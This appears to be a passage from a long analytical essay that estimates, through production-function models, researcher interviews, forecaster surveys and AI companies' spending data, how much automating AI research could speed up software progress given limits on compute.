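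The staff numbers are deliberately uneven, with a fivefold cut on one side and a fiftyfold increase on the other, because larger teams waste more effort. To discount for this, Greenblatt and Lifland raise the fivefold change to the power of 0.7 and the fiftyfold change to the power of 0.3, so each counts as a factor of a little over 3. Combined with the fiftyfold difference in speed, each step changes labour by a factor of about 160, before adjusting for quality.

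Putting that factor into the CES function with equal weights shows what different values of ρ imply for the two companies.

| ρ | SlowCorp compared with NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp compared with NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 times slower | 13 times faster |
| −0.2 | 23 times slower | 7 times faster |
| −1 | 80 times slower | 2 times faster |

In all three rows, SlowCorp is more than ten times slower than NormalCorp. Someone can therefore agree with Greenblatt about SlowCorp and still believe that more labour, however much is added, could at most double the speed of software progress. If ρ is −0.2, AutomatedCorp reaches his 20-fold speedup only if the higher quality of its staff is worth a further increase in working speed of about 670-fold. The thought experiment supports a large speedup only if adding labour speeds up progress roughly as much as removing it slows progress down.

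Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this problem with a farm that grows wheat using land and water. If the farm lost 99% of its water, it would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times more water would hardly help. AI companies might be like this farm, because they keep spending on both chips and salaries until neither is much scarcer than the other. Greenblatt and Lifland give two reasons to doubt this. Companies can't buy researchers who think ten times faster at any price, so today's workforce does not reflect a free choice. And the compute used in AI research has changed enormously without labour or compute becoming useless.

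The essay then describes hypothetical aliens with our compute whose researchers think fifty times slower than ours and are only as good as our median. For them, moving to human speed would be much like the step to AutomatedCorp. If they argued that they had already reached the point where faster staff stop helping, they would be wrong. Without independent evidence about where the limit lies, we have no better reason to think we are close to it. This is a good argument against assuming the ceiling is just above us, but it doesn't show how far away the ceiling is.

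Among the other objections in the essay's comments was that AI companies have built their methods around today's ratio of staff to chips, so SlowCorp would struggle to use its 625,000 chips per researcher. The commenter argued that if this ratio had always been normal, companies would have automated the search for good settings long ago and would train large models in a day. The fair comparison, on this view, is with a SlowCorp from that world, which would be less handicapped, though the commenter did not know how fast it would progress. This weakens the tenfold guess, because some of SlowCorp's difficulty comes from a sudden change in the ratio, and AutomatedCorp would have plenty of working time to adapt to such a change.

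Another reader pictured AI labour as more people with longer to think between experiments, and expected the extra thinking to bring quickly diminishing returns. Researchers develop their sense of which ideas will work mostly by running experiments, so a larger group that sees the same few results may not judge much better. A third reader suggested that a thousand research groups could find the same twenty insights fifty times over, and thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one. A reply in the comments noted that even if a harsh discount makes fifty times the staff worth only about a fivefold speedup, it doesn't reduce the fiftyfold increase in each researcher's speed.

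The longest exchange concerned the size of experiments. One commenter doubted that researchers could have developed today's reasoning models by running endless tests on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's small language model from 2019. Models that small may be too weak to learn to reason at all, in which case researchers would learn nothing from the tests. AutomatedCorp might avoid this problem by aiming for a smaller final model. It could plan a training run with about a thousandth of the compute it might otherwise use, then run many experiments close to that size. The commenter who proposed this estimated that it would sacrifice the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if research at the smaller scale went much faster.

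### What past growth in compute implies

Real companies have already worked with very different amounts of compute, so a test doesn't need imaginary ones. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that research compute grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the image-recognition model AlexNet helped start the deep learning boom, and 2025. Research staff grew far less. If labour and compute were strong complements, one of them should have been nearly useless for much of that period.

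Suppose, for illustration, that staff grew a thousandfold and ρ is −0.4. If labour and compute are equally important today, then compute was so scarce in 2012 that an unlimited number of extra researchers would have made progress only 6% faster, and hiring more deep learning researchers then would have been almost pointless. If they were equally important in 2012 instead, compute is now so plentiful relative to staff that doubling a company's chips would speed up its research by less than 2%. That is very hard to believe, given that companies spend billions of dollars a year on experiments.

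A shorter period gives a milder result. Ho and Whitfill use growth rates for OpenAI that correspond to compute spending rising about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Over three and a half years, this comes to roughly 100 times the compute and 20 times the staff. With equal weights on compute and labour today, the formula implies that unlimited labour at the start of that period could have produced a speedup of 1.2 times if ρ is −1, 2.9 times if it is −0.4, and 15 times if it is −0.2. A ρ of −1 is therefore incompatible with the view that many more excellent researchers would have helped a lot back then, but a ρ of −0.2, which implies a ceiling of 32 times today, is compatible with it.

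The argument is also weaker if the scarce input is large experiments. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% of the compute of the largest training run. If a company's total compute and its largest run both grow a hundredfold, it can run the same number of useful experiments as before. Its labour and its experiments may then have stayed roughly in balance, even though its total compute grew much faster than its labour. This would explain why AI companies keep buying chips, since they need more each year to run the same number of experiments at the new scale.

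This version implies that extra chips would be worthless to SlowCorp, because its few staff could not write the code for all the large experiments that its chips could run. But SlowCorp could surely benefit from more chips, for example by having a program search thousands of model designs or by running every test at full size. Large experiments may still be the main bottleneck, but a formula that treats labour and experiments as strict complements probably exaggerates that bottleneck.

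### A limit on experiment design and a limit on sequence

In the CES function, the fastest pace that unlimited labour can reach rises in proportion to compute, which is why past levels of compute are evidence about it. A different formula removes this connection:

S = √C × g(L)

Here g(L) grows like √L at first and then levels off at some maximum, such as 10. More compute always helps, and more labour helps until g reaches its maximum, whatever the amount of compute. At the maximum, researchers would choose the best possible experiments and run them without mistakes, so only more or larger experiments could speed up progress. If human researchers have always been well below that point, extra labour would have helped in 2012 and would still help today, even though the limit exists. The historical record therefore can't rule out such a limit.

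This formula has its own problems. If labour and compute kept growing together, labour would eventually become worthless, no matter how many chips sat unused. A maximum of 2 or 3 would mean that today's researchers are already close to the best possible, but the slow aliens could have believed the same of themselves with equal confidence. A maximum of 30 or 100 is easier to accept, but it would matter only once AI labour was extremely abundant.

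The other limit is time. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of an outstanding researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Experiments take time to finish, and some discoveries have to come after others. A line of research might move in four-week rounds, with three weeks of planning, coding and analysis and one week to run the experiment. AI that did all the staff's work instantly would shorten each round to one week, making this research at most four times faster. If the experiment took up half of each round, the research could go at most twice as fast.

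AutomatedCorp would face this problem in an extreme form. Its researchers work fifty times faster than people but its chips run at ordinary speed, so each researcher could do fifty days of work in the time a one-day test takes. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the company can avoid this delay by splitting its training runs across enough chips to finish them quickly. To the extent that it can't, the figure of 20 is too high.

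Researchers can reduce the waiting by testing many variations at once, stopping a run as soon as its outcome is clear, or using smaller models, though it is disputed whether small experiments are informative. Ho and Whitfill describe a proposal by the economist Phil Trammell for including the speed limit in models of AI progress. In his equation, research effort and the current quality of the software are complements, so suddenly adding many researchers can't improve the software by an enormous amount at once. The limit rises as the software gets better. Ho and Whitfill think this handles the problem of unlimited parallel work, but it also makes the model harder to estimate from data.

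## What AI researchers say about bottlenecks when asked

Greenblatt and Lifland guessed how much faster AutomatedCorp would be than an ordinary AI company. In March 2024, five people who had worked at AI companies answered a similar question in interviews published in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

### The five interviews

The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each person at their company. The copies had the same skills as that person but thought 30 times as fast, which gave the company 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. The company also had enough extra chips to run the copies, so running them did not reduce the compute available for experiments.

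Each researcher chose a large project they had worked on for at least a month, estimated how long it would have taken in this scenario, and explained what would have stopped it from going faster still. They then estimated how long 3, 10 and 30 years of normal AI progress would take with the copies, though some chose other periods. These later answers describe overall speedups because they include progress from larger training runs.

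| Researcher | Speedup of their own project | Time for the same AI progress | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2–2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 | 10; 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | No figure | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 | 3; 5–10 |

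The geometric mean, the usual average for multiples, is about 5. Without the third researcher it would be about 3.5. The fourth researcher expected the speedup to shrink over a longer period, while the first and fifth expected it to grow. One of the five thought progress would slow once the company had used up the readily available improvements, unless compute grew to match. Another expected that the next three to ten years would bring a discovery as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

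Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queuing for chips, so more labour would not bring an enormous speedup. The interviewers brought up ways around limited compute only after a researcher had mentioned the problem. Still, the scenario made labour abundant and kept compute on its previous trend, which made compute an obvious answer.

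The researchers agreed much less about how far labour could stretch the available compute. One thought the experimental part of a project would go 5% faster if no experiment had a bug, while two thought it would go two to five times as fast. They differed partly because they meant different things by "bug". Coding errors waste little time in large runs, because teams usually test the code at small scale first. But some experiments run perfectly and answer a misguided question, and one researcher thought avoiding these would bring a large gain.

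Estimates of the gain from better-designed experiments ranged from about 10% to fivefold. A sceptic argued that many people are already very good at choosing experiments, and that noisy results limit how good anyone can become. Another researcher suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case the copies could run more of those. Estimates of the gain from running smaller experiments ranged from 5% to tenfold. Most of the time in a small experiment goes to coding, so fast coders could run many more of them. But small tests would miss some methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), which works with GPT-3 and might do nothing for GPT-2.

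Some work would largely avoid the compute bottleneck. One researcher gave the examples of scaffolding and of fine-tuning, which uses little compute and is limited more by a shortage of talent. Other limits would remain even with unlimited chips. Robotics needs physical-world data, which arrives slowly, and a huge workforce might spend much of its time reviewing its own code. One researcher expected the company to have its AI workers do paid work and spend the earnings on more compute.

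The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks, and think their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews took place before coding agents were common, so the researchers were imagining AI systems unlike any they had worked with. Agents have since cut the coding time that slowed small experiments. Some of the speedup the five expected may therefore have happened already, and the rest may depend more on chips.

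### The labour exponent behind the answers

The interviews give a labour multiple and a progress multiple, which together imply a labour exponent. Take the average overall speedup of 5 and suppose that half of AI progress comes from software. The formula P = w·S + (1 − w) then gives

S = (5 − ½) / ½ = 9

The labour speedup is less than 900, because extra staff count for less than faster staff. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use a power of 0.6 for this discount, slightly harsher than the 0.7 used earlier. With their figure,

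L = 30 × 30^0.6 ≈ 231

a = ln 9 / ln 231 ≈ 0.40

The same steps give an exponent of 0.20 for an overall speedup of 2, and 0.67 for a speedup of 20. The five researchers' answers therefore cover more than the whole range Greenblatt finds plausible. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, the central value falls slightly, to 0.36.

An exponent of 0.40 is below the square-root rule's 0.5, but it is an average over a 231-fold increase in labour speed. A CES function with equal weights and a ρ of −0.15 also gives a software speedup of about 9 for a 231-fold increase, and it is nearly identical to the square-root rule for small increases. The interviews are therefore compatible with an exponent of 0.5 at today's labour speedups and a weaker effect as those speedups grow.

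### Other estimates of the speedup from full automation

To model what happens after AI fully automates AI research, Davidson and Houlden needed a starting estimate of how much faster software progress would become. They took their definition of full automation from the interviewers' scenario. For the estimate, they drew on the interviews and on *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind the AI 2027 scenario.

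| Basis of the estimate | Software speedup |
|---|---|
| The five interviews, direct answers | 10 |
| The five interviews, separate gains multiplied together | 28 |
| Polls about working with less compute | 21 |
| List of gains from AI that matches the best human coders | 5 |
| List of gains from AI that matches the best human researchers | 417 |
| Cobb-Douglas function | 15 |

They also considered the slow-corporations thought experiment, which they took to suggest a big multiplier without choosing a number.

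These estimates are not fully independent, because the first two come from the same five people. Davidson and Houlden got the 10 by doubling the average overall speedup of 5, because they attribute half of progress to software (the full formula gives 9). The 28 is double the 14 that results from multiplying each researcher's estimates for fewer bugs, better design and so on. Most of those estimates covered only the experimental part of a project, so their product isn't a speedup of AI progress as a whole. The third researcher also has a large effect on the result, with four answers that multiply to at least 400, although the same researcher expected overall progress to go only 20 times as fast. The fifth researcher's answers multiply to about 1.5, below that researcher's direct estimate of 3 to 10.

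The Cobb-Douglas estimate applies the square-root rule to this scenario. Staff who work 30 times as fast contribute a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5, and having 30 times as many staff contributes a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8, for a combined factor of about 15. Because the estimate assumes the rule, it can't count as evidence for the rule.

The estimate of 21 depends on a small poll and several guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned that researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own working time. To estimate the slowdown, they used an informal Slack poll in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast their work would go with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 0.6 times the current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 because they thought that research at leading AI companies needs more compute than safety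 research does. They extended the estimate to a thirtieth of the compute and got 22% of full speed, which means that researchers working 30 times as fast would get work done about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). They then multiplied the 7 by 3 to account for having 30 times as many researchers, which gave 21. They chose the 3 after brainstorming what the extra researchers could do.

Adjusting the median answer from 0.6 to 0.4 halves the estimated software speedup from staff who work 30 times as fast, from 14 to 7. Cutting compute to a tenth multiplies the speed of research by 0.1^b, where b is the exponent on compute, and the labour exponent is 1 − b. An answer of 0.6 therefore gives a labour exponent of 0.78, while 0.4 gives 0.60.

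The same six people thought that ten times more compute would make them only 1.18 times as fast, which implies a compute exponent of 0.07. Their answer about less compute implies 0.22. A Cobb-Douglas function has the same exponent in both directions, so the answers fit better with compute and labour being complements, where losing compute slows research a lot and gaining it helps little. But the individual answers about less compute ranged from 0.2 to 1, so this is weak evidence. A separate Twitter poll with 185 responses gave a speedup of between 1.2 and 2 times from ten times the compute, towards the high end of that range, which implies a compute exponent of up to 0.3.

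The estimate of 5 for AI coders comes from a list of specific gains. The largest, a factor of 1.5 to 3, comes from being free to move chips between projects. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that at present, a team that went from a fifth of the company's compute to all of it would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because its chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With nearly instant coding, the team could work about five times as fast, and the company could give each urgent project all the chips in turn. Kokotajlo and Lifland got 417 from a similar list for AI researchers, but they thought that was too high and settled on 25.

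They also asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researchers instead of its median ones. The median answer was a factor of 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that raising today's mix of staff to the level of the best would speed up research by a factor of about 2.5. If the respondents assumed a fixed stock of chips, their answer is hard to reconcile with a speed ceiling of 2, since better researchers alone would exceed it. However, the respondents were friends of the forecasters, and the question did not mention compute.

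Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 for the software speedup, with a median of 8, which is lower than all but one of the numerical estimates. They chose low values because earlier AI systems would have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. With L = 231, a speedup of 8 corresponds to a labour exponent of 0.38, but this exponent reflects both the compute bottleneck and their allowance for earlier progress. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 forecast with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts smaller research speedups before AI fully automates coding.

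### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a pilot survey on the likelihood of a large overall speedup in AI progress. The participants were 8 experts with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

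If this acceleration came entirely from software, software progress would have to be 5 times as fast if software accounts for half of overall progress, or 4 times as fast if it accounts for two thirds. Under the square-root rule, research labour would have to speed up by factors of 25 and 16, respectively. The question also counted faster growth in chips, but both groups thought that was unlikely. They thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate.

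The forecasters then supposed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, but the experts barely changed theirs, to 20.5%. The experts may have already expected such AI systems, or may have thought that other limits, such as compute, would still hold progress back. They gave the acceleration a better than even chance only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then. The medians are fragile because there were so few participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

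Three researchers at METR (2026) spent two hours playing themselves, with their real priorities, while pretending to have AI systems that could do tasks that take a person about 200 hours. Work seemed to go roughly three times as fast, and the researchers spent their time understanding results or checking what the agents had done, so their own attention was the obvious limit. But METR evaluates models and does not train leading ones, so a shortage of chips was less likely to limit its work than it would be at an AI company.

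### A survey for research managers

Cunningham and colleagues suggest several ways to measure how well labour and experiment compute can replace each other. An AI company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

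Suppose a manager answers 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8. Doubling an input with exponent b multiplies progress by 2^b, so the exponent is the base-2 logarithm of the answer. The exponent on compute is log₂ 1.4, or 0.49. The exponent on extra staff is log₂ 1.3, or 0.38, which includes the loss from working in parallel. Dividing by 0.7 to remove that loss gives a labour exponent of 0.54. Managers could also estimate how progress would change if their existing staff worked twice as fast, which would give the labour exponent without a guess about the loss from working in parallel.

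The manager's answer of 1.8 for increasing both inputs is very close to the 1.82 that a Cobb-Douglas function gives by multiplying the separate gains (1.3 × 1.4). An answer of 2.2 would have suggested that the inputs are complements, each worth more when the other grows too, and an answer of 1.6 would have suggested that they are substitutes.

In practice, the test would need very precise answers. The next table shows what a manager with perfect knowledge would say if labour and compute had equal weights and "more labour" meant faster staff. Increasing both inputs together would make progress exactly 2 or 10 times as fast in every row.

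| ρ | Twice one input | Product of the two separate gains | Ten times one input | Product of the two separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 10.0 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 1.95 | 2.77 | 7.7 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 1.91 | 2.45 | 6.0 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 1.82 | 3.3 |

Asked about doubling one input, a manager who rounds to the nearest tenth would answer 1.4 whether ρ is 0, −0.2 or −0.4, although the speed ceiling is infinite when ρ is 0 and about 6 when it is −0.4. The survey could therefore provide a useful exponent for small labour speedups but would be little help in estimating the ceiling. Questions about tenfold increases would distinguish the cases much better, but a manager who remembers the effect of doubling a team's chips has probably never seen its staff become ten times as fast.

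## Statistical estimates from company data and spending

AI companies' spending is also evidence of how well labour can replace compute. Since the mid-2010s, computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. How much companies responded by using more chips per researcher depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to the cost of a researcher. If σ is 1, a company that wants the cheapest mix will use twice as much compute per researcher, and the two will keep their shares of its budget. If σ is 2, it will use four times as much, and compute's share of the budget will grow. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, and compute's share will shrink. The CES formula gives the general relationship:

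ln(C/H) = σ × ln(p_H/p_C) + constant

Here H is the number of staff, C is research compute, and p_H and p_C are their prices. If compute per employee is plotted against relative prices, both as logarithms, with one point per company-year, σ is the slope of the best-fit line.

### Two estimates from the same four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted this line to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They gave each company its own constant to allow for lasting differences in productivity.

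Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. For pay, they used the financial statements of DeepMind and of OpenAI in its early years, and filled gaps with job postings, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips each company probably used, adjusted for the chips' speed.

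Their two regressions give opposite results on whether compute limits what faster research labour can do. The first combines labour with research compute, while the second replaces compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, because bigger models may need bigger experiments.

| Input combined with labour | σ | Standard error | Standard error allowing for doubtful data | Software speedup at L = 10 |
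|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 4.6 (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Frontier-size experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 1.0 (1.0 to 2.5) |

The last column uses the CES formula with equal weights. Its ranges extend two standard errors either side of the estimate, using the larger standard errors. Negative values of σ are counted as zero because the theory does not allow them.

With a σ of 2.58, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and staff who worked ten times faster would make software progress 4.6 times as fast. If software accounts for two thirds of AI progress, overall progress would be 3.4 times as fast. With a σ of zero, labour and compute are perfect complements, and the faster staff would not speed up software progress until the company could run more large experiments. The square-root rule gives a software speedup of 3.2, which falls between the two ranges.

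### Why counting experiments reverses the answer

Whitfill and Wu define the number of frontier-size experiments a company can run as

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If they can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest training run, x is 1,000.

The price of a frontier-size experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the amount of compute the experiment needs. Compute became cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same years, companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. If compute is measured in chips, companies spent a larger share on it as it became cheaper, as they would if chips could replace staff. But if it is measured in experiments, its price rose, and spending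 a larger share on it makes sense only if companies could not easily do without those experiments.

Even if the second regression is right, a company could get more experiments without buying more chips. AI could help to raise x. In this model, better algorithms do not increase the number of frontier-size experiments, because the company uses each efficiency gain to train a more capable AI system. But they would if the company stopped enlarging its AI systems for a while, as one commenter pointed out on an earlier version of the paper that Whitfill and Wu posted online.

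### How far to trust the regressions

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier-size experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation. Once the common term cancels, the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with relative wages, given the size of the training runs.

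Another commenter calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, when the company was known to have spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that such an error would not bias the slope as long as it was unrelated to relative wages. This is correct, but relative wages rose over the decade, so an error that also grew over the decade would be related to them.

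The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated and which years are included. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, though they describe their alternative regressions as qualitatively similar. At 0.89, labour and compute are mild complements, and a tenfold labour speedup would give a software speedup of 2.9, close to the square-root rule. With only data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with anything from moderate complements to strong substitutes. Better algorithms also let the same chips do more research, so compute has become cheaper than rental prices suggest. Correcting for this should bring the first estimate closer to 1.

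Cause and effect are also hard to separate. If researchers became better at using large amounts of compute, their pay and their compute could rise together, even if researchers and compute can't replace each other. Whitfill and Wu tried to remove this effect by using only the variation in pay that local wage levels predict, and got estimates of 2.77 and 0.13.

In the version posted online, Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the second regression because adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate if raw compute were the right input. They conceded that this argument was far from conclusive, since an added variable can make a flawed regression worse. In the published paper, they do not choose between the two. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive and said it was still unclear whether the need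 for experiment compute grows with training compute. The regressions therefore give little reason to raise or lower the exponent from one half.

### Spending shares as exponents

An exponent is easier to estimate than σ, because it takes only one year's accounts. Suppose research effort, R, follows a Cobb-Douglas function of staff and experiment compute, with an exponent of h on the number of staff. A company that gets its research effort at the lowest cost will hire until the last researcher adds just enough to justify the pay, and buy chips until the same is true of the last chip. With μ as the cost of one more unit of research effort, the steps are:

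R = H^h × C^(1 − h)

p_H = μ × h × R/H, so spending on staff is p_H × H = μ × h × R

p_C = μ × (1 − h) × R/C, so spending on compute is p_C × C = μ × (1 − h) × R

staff spending / total spending = h

A company that spends 30% of its research budget on staff and 70% on experiment compute would have an h of 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues show that h equals the staff share of spending for any production function with constant returns to scale. With a CES function, h describes only small changes from today's mix of staff and compute, so one year's accounts aren't enough to tell whether there is a speed ceiling.

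The exponent h is for extra staff, while the labour exponent, a, is for faster staff. If extra staff count with a power of 0.7, as in the earlier calculations, research effort is H^(0.7a) × C^(1 − a), and the ratio of the two exponents equals the ratio of spending:

staff spending / compute spending = 0.7a / (1 − a)

Under the square-root rule, this ratio is 0.7. A company for which the rule was exactly right would spend 70 cents on staff for every dollar it spent on experiment compute, so staff would make up 41% of its research budget.

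### What company accounts imply

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and others that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If the rest was research compute, the labour exponent was about 0.42.

Estimates of the labour exponent from OpenAI's 2024 spending vary widely depending on what counts as experiment compute. In the online discussion of his paper with Wu, Whitfill cited a press report that the company had spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which is exactly the ratio the square-root rule requires. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all research and development compute, or $4.5 billion excluding final training runs. If all of that $4.5 billion counts as experiment compute, salaries make up 13% of combined spending on staff and experiments, and the labour exponent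 is only 0.18.

The larger figure is probably too high for this purpose. Some of the work on synthetic data and unreleased models resembles a final training run more than an experiment, because the company would have to pay for it even if it knew which methods worked. The staff figure is too low because it counts salaries but not pay in shares. Both corrections would raise the exponent, though the accounts don't show by how much.

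The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research and development compute in the first three quarters of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of that year. Excluding final training runs, staff made up 30% of combined spending on staff and compute at MiniMax and 31% at Z.ai. These percentages rely on Denain and Wu's estimates of the share of compute spending that went to final training runs, which cover slightly different periods.

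The estimated cost of MiniMax's final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, for which Denain and Wu give a range of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers the staff share only to 28%. A larger problem is that the staff costs cover all employees, not just researchers, so the true shares are lower. Z.ai's share is also overstated because its compute figure omits hardware the company owns.

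Anthropic's accounts give only an upper limit on staff's share of research spending. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion for the first half of 2026, so operating costs were about $17 billion, of which $8.95 billion went on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the compute spending went to training, research and internal use, and its figures imply that partner fees and marketing cost about $3.1 billion. That leaves roughly $4.9 billion for staff and everything else. If final training runs took a tenth of the $5.93 billion, staff accounted for at most about 48% of the combined spending on staff and research compute.

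The real share is probably well below that. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. If all $4.9 billion had gone to staff, that would be more than $900,000 each for six months, with nothing left for rent, lawyers or software. Many of those employees also do not work in research.

| Accounts | Staff share | Labour exponent (a) | Software speedup at L = 10 |
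|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers, estimate from 2024 | 33% | 0.42 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI 2024, $1 billion of research compute | 41% | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI 2024, all compute except final runs | 13% | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax 2025 | 30% | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Z.ai 2025 | 31% | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 48% | At most 0.57 | At most 3.7 |

The last two columns are calculated from the spending figures and the power of 0.7. Most of the exponents are somewhat below 0.5. The accounts give some support for a labour exponent of about 0.4, but the two rows for OpenAI differ by more than 0.3 only because they use different definitions.

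### Whether companies choose the cheapest mix

A spending share equals an exponent only if the company could have bought a different mix of researchers and compute and chose not to. One commenter on Whitfill and Wu's work doubted that this condition holds. The commenter guessed that Anthropic would make 1.5 times as much progress with twice the researchers, but only 1.18 times as much with twice the chips. Those guesses imply exponents of 0.58 and 0.24, so if the condition held, Anthropic would have spent about two and a half times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter thought it spent only about 0.28 times as much, roughly a ninth of the predicted ratio.

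The guesses could be wrong, but a company might also differ from the textbook model. Whitfill replied that a company pays extra to grow its staff quickly and may get discounts when it buys chips in bulk. If recruiting and training make one more researcher cost much more than a salary, the exponent on staff is higher than the staff share of spending.

A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. Anthropic says in its share-offering documents that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company links its revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If Anthropic would have used more chips at the going price but couldn't get them, an extra chip was worth more than it cost, and the exponent on compute is higher than compute's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues accept that companies may not get the mix right, but argue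 that spending shares are still informative because they reflect what each company believes an extra researcher or chip is worth.

### AI labour also runs on chips

Company accounts put all research compute together, but some of it now does the work of staff. If a company spends $30 million on researchers and $70 million on research compute, labour's share of research spending is 30% when all the compute is treated as experiment compute. If $10 million of that compute runs coding agents and is counted as labour instead, the share rises to 40%.

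This made little difference in 2024, but it matters more after the 100-fold growth in coding inference that OpenAI reported in July 2026. Inference can't have started at more than 1% of the company's research compute, because its share would now be above 100%. A starting share of 0.1% would have grown to 10%, and a share of 0.01% to 1%. It isn't clear from OpenAI's statement which is closer. Cunningham and colleagues think inference still takes a small share of research spending compared with staff and experiments.

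They also use the inference share to estimate how much a better model helps research. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. An older study of how far inference compute can make up for a less capable model suggests that one more ECI point has the same effect as running 16% to 35% more AI researchers. One more point would increase total research effort by about 1% if inference takes 5% of research spending, and by 3% to 6% if it takes 20%. So as the inference share grows, each new model helps research more, even if models improve no faster than before.

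AI may add a lot to research today even if the inference share is small. The share measures what slightly more AI labour would be worth, while the labour speedup compares a company that has AI with one that has none. The first hour of an agent's work each day may be worth far more than it costs, even if the last is barely worth its cost. Spending data therefore help estimate the exponent a but can't provide the labour speedup L.

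AI labour also undermines the method that Whitfill and Wu used. They assumed that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025, and considered this borderline for 2024. Once agents do much of the work, wages are no longer the price of labour. Cheaper chips also make both experiments and AI researchers cheaper, so a fall in chip prices no longer shows how readily companies substitute between experiments and labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds that, as AI improves, the same chips supply more AI research labour and fewer tasks need a person. Both changes would alter the best division of spending, so exponents estimated from 2024 accounts may already be out of date.

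### Randomised experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Whitfill and Wu also planned randomised trials to measure σ. Cunningham and colleagues propose a trial that would randomly assign each team an amount of labour and experiment compute, so the result would not depend on whether managers had bought the right mix or given the most chips to the best teams.

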